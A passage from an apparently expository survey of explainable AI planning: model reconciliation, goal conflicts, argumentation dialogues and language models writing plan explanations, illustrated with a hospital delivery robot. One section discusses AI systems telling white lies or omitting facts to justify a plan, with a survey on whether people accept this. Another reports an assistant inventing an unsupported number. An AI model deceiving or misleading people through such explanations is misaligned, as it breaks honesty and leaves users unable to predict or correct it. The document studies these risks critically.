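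Even with a precise question, the new plan may be poor because the planner searched badly. Planners often stop before finding the best plan. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 constrained problems from planning-competition problems, using random questions of all seven types, and gave their planner three minutes for most of them. In one crew schedule for the International Space Station, replacing a single action nearly doubled the length of the plan, from 2,880 to 5,421. The replacement could be a very bad idea, or the planner could have missed a better schedule that includes it. Reporting only the difference hides this uncertainty, so it would be more accurate to call the new plan the best one found in three minutes.

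The result is easier to interpret when the alternative plan is shorter. In a problem about moving and stacking crates, replacing one action shortened the plan by about a third. Every plan that satisfies the extra constraint is also valid for the original problem, so the planner could have chosen the shorter plan at the start, and the correct answer to "why not?" is that there was no good reason.

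Like every explanation drawn from the model alone, the comparison also doesn't show how the planner chose the original plan. The planner produces the alternative only after somebody asks, and may never have considered it before.

The planner found no alternative in 86 of the 840 problems, and in 30 of the 120 that forbade an action. Krarup and colleagues had excluded problems that were provably unsolvable, but could not determine whether these had solutions. Sarwar faces the same difficulty in systems that combine discrete actions with continuously changing quantities, where no general method can always decide whether a plan exists. He proposes checking everything the system could do within a fixed limit. If none of it reaches the goal, the user at least knows there is no plan within that limit.

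Once the system knows that an alternative is impossible, it can look for the obstacle. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) shows how to do this for classical planning problems. The system simplifies the problem until it can be solved, then finds *landmarks*, which are conditions that every plan for the simplified problem must make true at some point. A landmark that can't be achieved in the stricter problem explains why that problem has no plan. If the method were extended to problems with times, the system could tell the nurse that the robot would have to board the lift by minute 14 but can't board before minute 15. Krarup and colleagues warn that times and quantities greatly increase the number of ways to simplify a problem, so they suggest loosening only the constraint that came from the person's question.

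### Too many conflicts to mention

Conflicts have an advantage over a replanned route because they apply to every possible plan, not just the one the planner found. But the system must prove that no plan achieves the conflicting goals together, and the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals. A larger version of the family's day, with 19 goals, has 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. Fouilhé and colleagues computed all of these before their study to spare participants the wait, so nobody could add a goal during it.

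A list of 224 conflicts is too long to expect anyone to read. One conflict is enough to show that the goals are incompatible, but resolving it may leave others. A single correction is more useful to someone who wants a workable plan, because it resolves all the conflicts at once.

The simplest way to choose a correction is to take the smallest, since people tend to give each other short explanations, but the smallest may not be the best. In the example with two conflicts, dropping the match removes only one goal, but if the match were worth 4, the family would do better to drop both cooking and shopping.

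*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) suggests showing only conflicts that involve a goal the person has just added, so that she can judge her latest decision. This shortens the list only if her earlier goals could not all be achieved together, since otherwise every conflict must involve a new goal. If they could not, she might withdraw the new goal and find that there is still no plan that achieves the rest.

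The system can also ask people to rank their goals and then choose the explanations that fit the ranking. This brings the answer closer to what they care about, but always protecting the most valuable goals can go wrong. In the 19-goal version, the parent's drink with friends is worth 3, the highest value of any activity. Yet the best selection, worth 27 out of a possible 37, leaves the drink out, because keeping it would mean dropping other activities worth at least as much.

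## Fitting the explanation to what the person already believes

A plan often surprises someone because their beliefs differ from the planner's. The plan may be the best one given what the planner knows but look wrong given what the person knows. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call an explanation based only on the planner's own knowledge a "soliloquy". They propose *model reconciliation* instead. The system compares its planning model with the user's model, which consists of the user's beliefs about the situation, the available actions and the goal. It then tells the user the corrections that make the plan look best to them too. Krarup and colleagues instead add the user's constraint to the planner's problem and leave the user's beliefs unchanged.

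A system can sometimes avoid having to explain by choosing the plan the person expects, even if that plan is less efficient. The hospital robot can't do this, because the nurse expects it to take the lift, and taking the lift would make it miss the deadline.

### Which corrections are enough

Suppose the nurse mistakenly thinks that the lift is running and that the ramp takes 10 minutes instead of 14. The table shows how the two routes look to her after each possible explanation.

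| What the system tells her | Arrival by lift | Arrival by ramp | Route that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 10 | Lift |
| The ramp takes 14 minutes | 8 | 14 | Lift |
| The lift is closed from minute 5 to minute 15 | 17 | 10 | Ramp |
| Both facts | 17 | 14 | Ramp |

Telling her about the closure is enough to explain why the robot took the ramp. If she learned only the ramp's true time, the robot's choice would look worse, because the lift would then seem six minutes faster instead of two. Telling her both facts also works, but she doesn't need the ramp's time.

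To make this precise, Chakraborti and colleagues break each model into single facts, such as "this action has this precondition", "the goal includes this" or "this action costs this much". An explanation is a set of changes to the user's model, and every change must bring it closer to the planner's. Let *C*(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π in model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. For the robot, the cost is the arrival time. If the explanation turns the user's model into *M*′, then it is

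- *complete* if *C*(π, *M*′) = *C*\*(*M*′), so that no other plan looks better to her;
- *minimally complete* if no complete explanation makes fewer changes;
- *monotonic* if it is complete and stays so whichever of the remaining differences she learns about later;
- *minimally monotonic* if no monotonic explanation makes fewer changes.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, likewise defines an explanation as an update to the person's model after which the robot's best plan is also the best plan in that model.

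For the nurse, the closure alone is both a minimally complete and a minimally monotonic explanation, since the ramp still looks best after she learns its true time. The two kinds of explanation differ if the hospital also has a service corridor that takes 15 minutes and the nurse believes it takes 12. Telling her about the closure is then a complete explanation, because she believes the ramp takes 10 minutes and so is faster than the corridor. But if a colleague later mentions that the ramp takes 14 minutes, the corridor looks faster and the robot's choice looks wrong again. The shortest monotonic explanation therefore gives the closure and the corridor's true time. It can leave out the ramp's true time, because 14 minutes is less than 15.

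Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of the Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Before it moves, it must tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so its plan for carrying a block is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. The user doesn't know about the requirements for moving or that tucking lowers the torso, so she sees no reason for the robot to tuck its arm. The minimally complete explanation is that the robot must tuck its arm before it moves. But if she later learns that it must also lower its torso, she will think the plan is missing a step. The minimally monotonic explanation is that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

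This second explanation doesn't contain the first, and it has a weakness. A plan counts as optimal even if another plan ties with it, so a user who knows only that the torso must be low could ask why the robot didn't only crouch, which seems to take as many steps. Crouching alone isn't enough because the arm must be tucked in too, but the monotonic explanation leaves that out.

### Searching through possible models

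To find a minimally complete explanation, the system starts from the person's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. After each attempt, it works out the best plan in the corrected model. It stops at the first model in which no plan beats the robot's. To save time, it begins with corrections that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would expect.

To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the system starts from its own model and puts the person's errors back in. It looks for the largest set of errors that leaves the plan looking right in any combination, and tells her about the rest. In the corridor example, the system can put back her figure of 10 minutes for the ramp, but not her 12 minutes for the corridor or her belief that the lift is running. Once a set of errors makes the plan look wrong, the system can skip every larger set that contains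 it. In one group of tests, this reduced the number of models it had to examine from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

Chakraborti and colleagues created artificial users by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the planner's model, and tried four problems in each of three domains.

| Domain | Differences between the models | Corrections in a minimally complete explanation | Corrections in a minimally monotonic one |
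|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Rovers | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Package delivery | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

How much a short explanation can leave out thus depends on the domain. In package delivery, the person needs to hear nearly everything. The search also slows down as the number of differences grows. One blocks-world problem took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. A faster version uses three simpler checks instead of calculating the best plan, but it can stop too soon. In two of the delivery problems, it returned three corrections when the shortest complete explanation has five, so the robot's plan would still not have looked best to the person.

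Even an exact search may find several explanations of the same length. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people prefer some of these to others, although the theory treats them as equal. The theory also assumes that a person with the right facts can find the best plan as reliably as the planner can. That is reasonable when she is comparing two routes to a ward, but with a plan of several hundred steps, she might have every relevant fact and still not see why the plan is best.

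### Refuting every plan the person has in mind

Sometimes the person expects a plan where there is none. Sarwar applies model reconciliation to this case, again for systems with continuously changing quantities. In his warehouse example, a robot must carry a box across a grid of cells. Its battery holds 10 units of charge and drains at a rate of 2 in an ordinary cell and 4 in a cell where oil has spilled. The person doesn't know about the oil or about some of the obstacles, so she believes that the robot can make the delivery. The system repeats a cycle:

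1. Find a route in the person's model, ignoring the battery for now.
2. Check the route for obstacles in the system's own model. If something blocks it, add the obstacle to the person's model and return to step 1.
3. If the route is clear, check whether the battery would last according to the person's own model. If not, drop the route, because she and the system already agree that it fails.
4. Otherwise, check the battery in the system's model. The route fails there too, so find a minimal conflict, like the family's cooking and match, among the conditions that the route must meet. Use it to explain the failure and update her model.
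5. Stop when her model contains no more routes.

The final explanation is a summary of all the corrections. The third step reduces how much the system has to explain, letting it drop about 44% of the candidate plans in the warehouse example and 72% in a second example about controlling a water level. On average, the system took 0.2 seconds to explain why one plan fails and about 23 minutes to deal with all of them. This result also holds only within a fixed limit on the number of cells the robot may visit. The method doesn't explain why one workable plan is better than another.

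Explaining why a request is impossible can require facts that the nurse didn't need before. If she asks the robot to reach the ward by minute 13, her model contains two plans that would work, taking the lift and arriving at minute 8 or taking the ramp and arriving at minute 10. The closure rules out the lift, but she would then suggest the ramp, so the system also has to tell her that the ramp takes 14 minutes. She didn't need that fact to understand why the robot took the ramp, but without it she would still think the robot could arrive by minute 13.

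### Finding out what the person believes

All these methods need a model of what the user believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the system already has one, but in practice a robot isn't given a list of the nurse's beliefs. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, use the person's own arguments to reveal what she believes. She can ask for the reasons behind a decision or any premise the system has used, and she can refute its claims with her own arguments. The system can support its claims and refute hers. When she has no more questions or objections, she signals that she understands. If the nurse objects that the lift would get the robot there by minute 8, the system can tell that she doesn't know about the closure and answer with that fact alone.

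This dialogue, unlike those that only test whether a finished plan is valid, aims to help the person understand the system's point of view, even if she still disagrees with it. It updates a set of facts describing what she thinks *the system* believes. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that the dialogue always ends and always succeeds, meaning that the system's arguments, once added to these facts, imply the decision. The definition almost guarantees success, because the update keeps the system's premises and drops whatever contradicts them. In their worked example, the person refutes one of the system's premises, the system has no reply, and the dialogue still counts as successful. Similarly, a nurse who has just ridden in the lift could finish a successful dialogue having learned only that the robot wrongly believes the lift is closed.

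Vasileiou and colleagues first tested the dialogue method on simulated pairs of knowledge bases with 200 to 800,000 formulas. In 62 of 64 settings, the dialogue brought the two sides' knowledge closer together than a single explanation calculated in advance. But the longest dialogues averaged 556 moves, more than most people would tolerate.

They then studied 97 people who had to find out why a home robot called Roomie was disconnected from the internet. One group received a single explanation based on the information they were given in the introduction to the task. The other group could choose from four questions and stop whenever they liked.

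| Group | People | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one question | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The differences between the two main groups were statistically significant, but they don't show that argument itself helps people understand. Each of the four comprehension questions had four possible answers, so guessing would have earned about one point. The single-explanation group scored well below that, which suggests that the explanation lacked the facts needed to answer the questions or pointed people towards wrong answers. People in the dialogue group could get more information, and no group received all that information in one text. The last two rows of the table are even harder to interpret, since people who chose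 to ask more questions may have been more interested from the start. In addition, the task was to diagnose a fault, not to understand a plan.

The system can also use a dialogue to estimate the user's model for later use. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, start with several possible models and give each the same probability. When either side makes an argument, the system assigns it a probability *p* based on the person's confidence in it. The system then rescales the probabilities of the models that agree with the argument so that they add up to *p*, and those of the other models so that they add up to 1 − *p*.

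The nurse might believe that the lift is running or closed, and that the ramp takes 10 or 14 minutes. That makes four possible models, each with a probability of 0.25. If she argues that the lift is running and *p* is 0.9, the two models with a running lift rise to 0.45 each and the other two fall to 0.05 each. The system still doesn't know how long she thinks the ramp takes, but it doesn't need to, because telling her that the lift is closed is a complete explanation either way.

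People's stated confidence isn't a reliable probability. Tang and colleagues draw on prospect theory, which holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. They convert each person's stated confidence into a probability using two parameters specific to that person. With one setting of these parameters, a confidence of 0.6 becomes a probability of 0.67.

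The test of the method used data from 184 of the 200 people recruited. Each participant discussed with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. In each of up to five rounds, the participant rated an argument from the assistant, picked one of three counterarguments and ranked four views of the venue. The method then had to predict the next ranking from the earlier rounds.

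- It predicted the rankings significantly better than two earlier argumentation-based methods in every round tested (*p*-values of 0.006 or less).
- Three rounds of data gave better personal parameters than one or two.
- In rounds two to four, it also beat two simpler versions of itself, one with the same parameters for everyone and one that took stated confidence at face value. In round five, neither difference was significant (*p*-values of 0.64 and 0.43).
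- When the task was to estimate how strongly people believed individual arguments, it did no better than the version that took their confidence at face value.

The personal parameters therefore have a modest and uneven benefit. They are also hard to learn in practice, since the system needs people to rank whole sets of beliefs, and a nurse on a busy ward won't rank four sets after every answer. The participants were discussing a venue, so we don't yet know whether the method works for disagreements about plans.

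The mistake may also be the robot's. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that allows corrections in both directions. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model compares her question with the robot's stored information about objects and actions, and reports the first mismatch it finds. The system therefore doesn't need a full model of the user. If the robot refuses because a microwave is recorded as closed, she can reply that it is open, and the system overwrites the record. She can correct facts about the current scene, but she can't teach the robot a new skill. As with the driver who changed the weight of his van, the result depends on whether the correction is right.

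### Convenient omissions and white lies

The shortest explanation convinces the nurse that the ramp is the right route, but it leaves her believing that the ramp takes 10 minutes, so she will expect the medicine four minutes too early. She will also predict the robot's next trips wrongly. If the lift reopened at minute 10 tomorrow, she would expect the robot to take the ramp because she thinks it would be two minutes quicker. The robot would take the lift, which would actually be quicker by two minutes. A monotonic explanation doesn't prevent these errors, because it protects only today's plan.

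Chakraborti and colleagues think it is useful for a system to be able to leave things out, and point out that doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors. But when a system chooses facts by how well they defend its plan, nothing prompts it to include other facts the listener might care about.

A false explanation can be shorter still. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, describe two rescuers searching a building after an earthquake. One takes a roundabout path because rubble blocks the direct one in several places. To justify the path truthfully, he would have to report every blockage. He could instead falsely say that a certain door is blocked, which would explain the path in one sentence. The search described above could produce the same lie if its corrections did not have to be true. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives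 the example of a personal assistant that tells its owner white lies to make him eat healthily.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people about the rescue scenario. Of these, 49 imagined explaining their path to a human teammate, 48 imagined explaining it to a robot, and 50 judged a robot explaining its path to a human. Many accepted the white lie, including about 60% of those whose teammate was a robot. This support disappeared when they learned that the teammate would probably find out, except among those lying to a robot. Across all the kinds of deception in the survey, people tended to be clearly for or clearly against.

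The survey also included a true explanation that the rescuer had not used when planning, namely that the left and right parts of the building don't connect in the upper half of the map. This explanation is sound but not faithful, and people liked it. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected, and support was even higher in the other two groups. These answers are limited evidence of what people will tolerate, since the questions were hypothetical and nobody was asked to imagine being the one deceived.

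The most direct safeguard against lies is to keep requiring every correction to agree with the planner's model. This excludes deliberate falsehoods, but not omissions or mistakes in the model. A system that needs a short answer can also look for a true summary, such as that the two halves of the building aren't connected, before anyone considers a false one.

For further guidance, Chakraborti and Kambhampati turn to medicine, where doctors have long debated whether they may deceive patients for their own good.

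- *Consent.* A patient who doesn't know the facts can't properly agree to a treatment. In the British case of Chester v Afshar (2004), a surgeon was at fault for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis, although the patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation. It is unclear whether users could meaningfully consent in advance to a machine that may deceive them.
- *Exceptional use.* One set of guidelines allows placebos only if the condition often responds to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient has a strong need for some prescription.
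- *Cumulative harm.* A placebo works only while patients trust their doctors, and each deception that comes to light reduces that trust. A robot that had lied about the lift once would find it harder to convince the nurse when the lift really was closed.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati doubt that these norms carry over directly to robots. Patients and doctors both know their roles, and both expect the patient to regain independence when the treatment ends. People who work with a robot have no such understanding with it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that people have to agree on what machines may do, and that better algorithms won't settle the matter.

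Omissions are easier to deal with, because a hospital can decide which facts the robot must always mention. If the arrival time were one of them, the nurse would read, "The lift is closed until minute 15, so the robot is coming by the ramp and will arrive at minute 14." This is a few words longer than the minimal explanation, but she would know when to expect the medicine.

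## Using language models to write arguments and explanations

Most of the methods described so far calculate which facts explain a plan, but their results are sets, graphs or lines of a planning language. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, can turn these results into an answer that a nurse can read. It can also write the arguments itself, or even make the plan, but other programs can check less of the work as the model does more of it.

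| What the model does | What another program can check | Where errors can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Translates questions and answers for a planner | The plan and the calculated explanation | The wording of the question or answer |
| Writes arguments that a solver then judges | The step from the arguments to the verdict | The arguments, their scores and the links between them |
| Makes the plan and explains it | The plan, given a correct planning model | The plan and every sentence of the explanation |

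### Translating for a planner

Fouilhé and colleagues' system answers questions about conflicting goals. For example, if the family's plan includes the sports match, a parent might type "How can I find time to cook dinner?" The system gives each translation task to a separate copy of the language model GPT-4.1-mini.

1. The *question translator* identifies the type of question ("how") and its topic (cooking).
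2. If the topic isn't on the list of goals yet, the *goal translator* writes it as a formula. For example, "never bring kids shopping" becomes a formula stating that the children are never at the store. Cooking is already on the list, so the system skips this step.
3. The *explanation engine*, which contains no language model, looks up the corrections that keep cooking and returns the set {match}.
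4. The *explanation translator* tells the parent that they would have to cancel the match.

The third step is exact, provided the planning model is right. The others depend on a language model, and the researchers tested some of them more thoroughly than others. They checked 100 random questions by hand, and the question translator had identified both the type and the topic correctly in 91. Most of its errors were in where it sent the question. Sometimes it asked for a clarification it didn't need, and sometimes it treated a new question as a follow-up and sent it straight to the explanation translator, which then answered without a new calculation.

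The 91% figure may be too high for questions that people phrase themselves. Participants took 61.7% of their 1,679 questions from suggestions written by another copy of the model, and these are probably easier to classify. Users can catch some errors because the interface restates a question as the system understood it before giving the calculated answer.

The goal translator's accuracy is unknown because the researchers switched it off during the study so that everybody worked on the same task. They also did not measure whether the explanation translator's summaries were correct. This translator receives both the conflicts and the corrections, and may select from them or condense them. In the version of the family's day in which the match clashes with both cooking and shopping, the corrections are {match} and {cooking, shopping}. A summary that said "drop the match, cooking or shopping"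 would name the right goals, but a family that dropped only cooking would still have no workable plan, because the match would still clash with shopping. The system could catch this error by running the planner without the goals that the summary suggests dropping.

### Adapting the wording to the reader

In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) use language models before and after planning. In their system, COMPASS, a model first turns a written description of the problem into a file the planner can read. In their main example, three robots and a worker must lay foundations, install wiring and pipes, and finish the rooms on a building site, with at least a 95% chance of completing the job. After the planner finds a plan, a model explains it to one of three kinds of reader: robotics experts, finance and administrative staff, or people with no special knowledge.

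COMPASS adjusts the prompt, the text that instructs the model. It uses feedback and earlier interactions to estimate the reader's attention and understanding, which it can't observe directly. From these estimates it calculates which tone, level of detail and format the reader is most likely to accept. Model reconciliation instead looks for the particular facts a person has wrong. COMPASS might work out that a nurse is tired and needs a shorter message, but it couldn't learn from these estimates that she doesn't know about the lift closure.

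A mistake in the planner's input file would affect both the plan and its explanation. Suppose the model wrote the hospital robot's deadline as minute 18 instead of minute 16. The planner could then send the robot by the lift, and the explanation would give its arrival time as minute 17, one minute early. Both would be correct according to the file, but the robot would arrive one minute after the real deadline. Vázquez and colleagues instruct the model to check for missing information, such as the required chance of success, but this check wouldn't catch a wrong deadline. Experts can also review the file before planning starts, and a reviewer who knows the real deadline could correct it.

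### A lunar rover and an invented number

In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such explanations agree with the planner. Their planner, modelled on the needs of NASA's VIPER rover mission, chooses three drilling sites and a route between them that should take less than 24 hours. Scientists question the plan through an assistant that can look up mission documents and results, or run the planner again with a different start time, site or order of visits.

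The researchers wrote 115 questions and compared four versions of the assistant, all using the model GPT-5.4. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the planner's outputs and the documents supported each factual claim in the answers.

| What the assistant had | Claims with support |
|---|---|
| The question only | 26.7% |
| Instructions on how to answer | 56.1% |
| Instructions and tools for running the planner | 72.6% |
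| Instructions, tools, documents and stored results | 90.9% |

Ho and colleagues call this score "faithfulness", but it is closer to a measure of soundness, since it shows whether the facts in an answer match the planner's results. An answer can score high without explaining how the planner chose the route. The assistant is instructed not to mention the planner's reward function or value estimates, on which the choice depends, so that the scientists read only terms they know.

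The full version called the right tools with the right settings for only 46.8% of the questions. Some of these failures were harmless, because the assistant can find a correct answer in another way. But if the assistant runs the planner with the wrong start time and reports the result accurately, the planner's output supports its answer, but the answer doesn't address the user's question.

Invented details can also be hard to notice in fluent answers. The plan takes 20.15 hours, so when asked how much time it left under the 24-hour limit, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 3.85 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers also tried as the assistant, added that the third drilling segment accounted for 1.4 hours of this margin, a number that no tool had produced. A program could catch many such errors by comparing every number in an answer with the planner's output.

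The assistant was less reliable on questions about reasons than on questions about facts. It gave the right duration of the plan however the researchers phrased the question. But when they asked in different ways how the planner weighs the scientific value of a site against uncertainty about it, the assistant sometimes gave the correct formula, a weighted sum, and sometimes wrongly claimed that uncertainty is only used to break ties.

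The scores depend on a language model's judgement. The researchers labelled 50 answers by hand and compared their labels with each judge's using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.621, just above the researchers' minimum of 0.6. GPT-5.4 scored −0.095, so its judgements can't replace the researchers' own. GPT-5.4 was the judge when Claude Opus 4.8 was the assistant, so the resulting support score of 65.3% can't be used to determine which model is the better assistant.

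### Writing arguments for a formula to weigh

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that decides whether a claim is true. Unlike the systems above, in which a planner supplies the content of the explanation, this one has a language model supply it and uses a formula only to reach the verdict.

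1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. It can then do the same for each of those arguments.
2. The model gives each argument a score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it.
3. A fixed formula combines the scores into a final strength for the claim. The system accepts the claim if this strength is above 0.5.

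Arguments here can support one another as well as attack, and they succeed by degrees. Let *v*₁ to *v*ₙ be the strengths of the arguments that attack a statement. Their combined force is

*a* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂) … (1 − *v*ₙ)

or 0 if there are none. The supporting arguments have a combined force *s*, calculated in the same way. If the statement starts with a score of *v*₀, then

strength = *v*₀ − *v*₀(*a* − *s*) if *a* ≥ *s*
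strength = *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀)(*s* − *a*) if *s* > *a*

The system starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and works towards the claim. In one example, the claim is that Spain once banned the works of the astronomer Kepler. The supporting argument scores 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. With a neutral starting confidence of 0.5, the claim's strength would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The researchers report 0.75, which fits a starting confidence of about 0.7.

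The method lets people correct a specific step in the reasoning. Suppose the claim that the hospital robot should take the ramp starts with a score of 0.5. The model gives 0.8 to the argument that the robot will arrive on time by the ramp, and 0.9 to the objection that the lift is quicker. The claim ends at 0.45, so the system rejects it. The nurse then adds that the lift is closed, with a score of 0.95. This reduces the objection's strength to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.045, and the claim rises to about 0.88. Freedman and colleagues prove that strengthening or adding an argument on the claim's side never weakens the claim, and that doing so on the other side never strengthens it, whereas asking a chatbot to reconsider offers no such guarantee.

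However, weighing arguments by degree is unsuitable for conditions that a plan must meet. Suppose the claim is that the robot should take the lift, and the objection that it would then miss the deadline scores 0.9. Two supporting arguments, that the lift is the usual route and that it saves battery, score 0.8 each, so their combined force is 0.96. The claim then reaches 0.53, and the system accepts a plan that fails. If the model's starting confidence were 0.7, the claim would still end at 0.67 even if the objection scored 1. A planner should therefore rule out plans that fail these conditions before using a formula like this one to weigh the rest.

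### How accurate the arguments make the verdict

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for GPT-4o mini, one of the strongest of the seven. For the chain-of-thought column, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The methods in the last two columns use one argument for the claim and one against.

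| Claims | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Arguments, claim starts at the model's confidence | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 77% | 75% | 74% | 66% |
| Medicine | 74% | 72% | 71% | 62% |

If the claim starts at the model's own confidence, using arguments lowers accuracy only slightly, and occasionally raises it. In the last column, where the arguments alone decide the verdict, accuracy falls by seven to nine points. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from the starting confidence, for which the model gives no reasons. A person who asks why the system accepted a claim may find that the two arguments nearly cancel out and that the verdict came from the model's high starting confidence.

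These are small models from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher. The larger GPT-4o, which the researchers tried only on the medical claims, reached 85% with a direct answer and 83% with arguments.

Freedman and colleagues call the resulting explanations faithful because the formula computes the verdict from the displayed arguments and scores. The claim holds for the final calculation but not for the model's choice of arguments or the scores, since nothing shows why the model gave one argument 0.85 and another 0.70.

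*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same division of labour for decisions in general. The model generates arguments, each linked to its source passage, and a solver evaluates them. In the paper's medical example, the system recommends a drug because it treats the patient's condition. A physician adds that this patient can't safely take it, and the solver recalculates the recommendation. The links would help her find invented premises, though she would still have to read the passages. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether checking and correcting the arguments might take people longer than making the decision themselves.

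### Turning agents' text into an argument graph

Language models often work in teams of *agents*, copies with different roles that exchange messages and write documents together. Their discussion of a plan may contain hundreds of claims in ordinary prose. In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) try to make such text checkable. They reason that people can't inspect one another's brains either, and instead judge each other's arguments.

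In their demonstration, a team of expert agents writes a risk assessment by asking what could go wrong with a system. The pipeline then processes the text in four steps:

1. A language model marks the passages that make a claim or give a reason.
2. A classifier looks at pairs of passages and decides whether the first supports the second, attacks it or has nothing to do with it.
3. A program builds an argument graph from these links and adds a list of facts supplied by the user.
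4. A solver finds sets of claims that can stand together, and the program lists every claim that a fact attacks. The agents can then revise the claims.

The researchers measured the first two steps with F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the program's findings that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds). On a collection of student essays, GPT-4.1 scored 94.44 out of 100 for deciding which words belong to an argument and 86.97 for finding the exact beginning and end of each passage. Exact boundaries can matter because "the lift is closed" and "the lift is closed until minute 15" share most of their words but support different plans.

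Classifying the links was harder. On a collection of short argumentative texts, GPT-4.1 achieved a macro F1 of 0.81, the average of its F1 scores for support, attack and no relation. The pipeline uses a much smaller model, which scored 0.79 and needs little enough compute to run on every pair.

Errors add up over a chain of links. If each link were right 81% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of five links would be completely right only 0.81⁵ ≈ 35% of the time. This is only an illustration, because an F1 score isn't the share of links that are right, and real errors are unlikely to be independent. A wrong link also doesn't always change the conclusion. Vasileiou and colleagues cite similar evidence from writing argumentative essays, where models do well on separate tasks but worse when the tasks form a chain.

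The average score also doesn't show which kinds of errors the classifier makes, and some matter more than others. In the detailed results, the smaller model found only about 70% of the attacks and reported a link in about 19% of the pairs that had none. A document with 100 passages has 9,900 ordered pairs, nearly all of them unrelated, so at that rate the classifier would add about 1,850 false links. This estimate is likely to be too high, because distant passages are probably easier to recognise as unrelated than those in the short test texts, and the pipeline can compare only nearby sections. But the researchers did not measure the error rate on the agents' own reports.

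Cakar and Kristensson checked whether the graphs look plausible. The risk assessment had about one attacking link for every twelve supporting links, while a 2008 debate between the US presidential candidates Barack Obama and John McCain had one for every four. This suggests that the classifier responds to real disagreement, though it doesn't show that individual links are right. The pipeline also found contradictions that they had planted by writing facts that contradicted chosen statements, but this demonstration doesn't measure how often the pipeline misses contradictions or raises false alarms.

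### What the solver guarantees

A formal solver guarantees that the arguments it accepts are consistent with one another and defended against every attack in the graph, but it cannot check whether the graph itself is right. The hospital's three arguments show how one wrong link can change the result under the grounded rule.

| Graph the solver receives | What it accepts |
|---|---|
| Closure → Lift → Ramp (correct) | Closure and Ramp |
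| Lift → Ramp, with the attack from Closure missing | Closure and Lift |
| Closure → Lift, with the attack from Lift missing | Closure and Ramp |
| Closure → Lift → Ramp → Closure, with a false attack added | Nothing |

The solver works correctly in every row. In the second row, it accepts both that the lift is closed and that the lift is quicker, because nothing in the graph connects the two. In the third, it reaches the right conclusion despite the error in the graph, so a right conclusion doesn't prove that the graph is correct.

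The premises may also be false, for example if a model relies on last week's closure notice. Cakar and Kristensson's list of facts can expose a false premise, but only if somebody has added the relevant fact to it.

Finally, the graph may lack an important objection because the language model didn't write it. The model in Freedman and colleagues' system writes at most one argument against each statement, so it might write that the ramp is slow and omit that the bed is blocking it. Fan's translation of planning problems avoids this by generating an attack for every precondition of every action, which makes its list of objections complete relative to the planning model.

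### Letting the model make the plan as well

A language model can also do the planning itself. Earlier studies found that models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems, and Fouilhé and colleagues gave this as a reason for keeping the planner separate. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated 2026) shows that the strongest models no longer have this limitation.

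The researchers wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from a planning competition, including some with hundreds of blocks to stack. The models could not use tools, and a problem counted as solved only if a separate program found the plan valid. They also replaced all the names with random strings, which doesn't affect conventional planners, so that a model could not rely on knowing what a truck or a block is.

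| Program | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |

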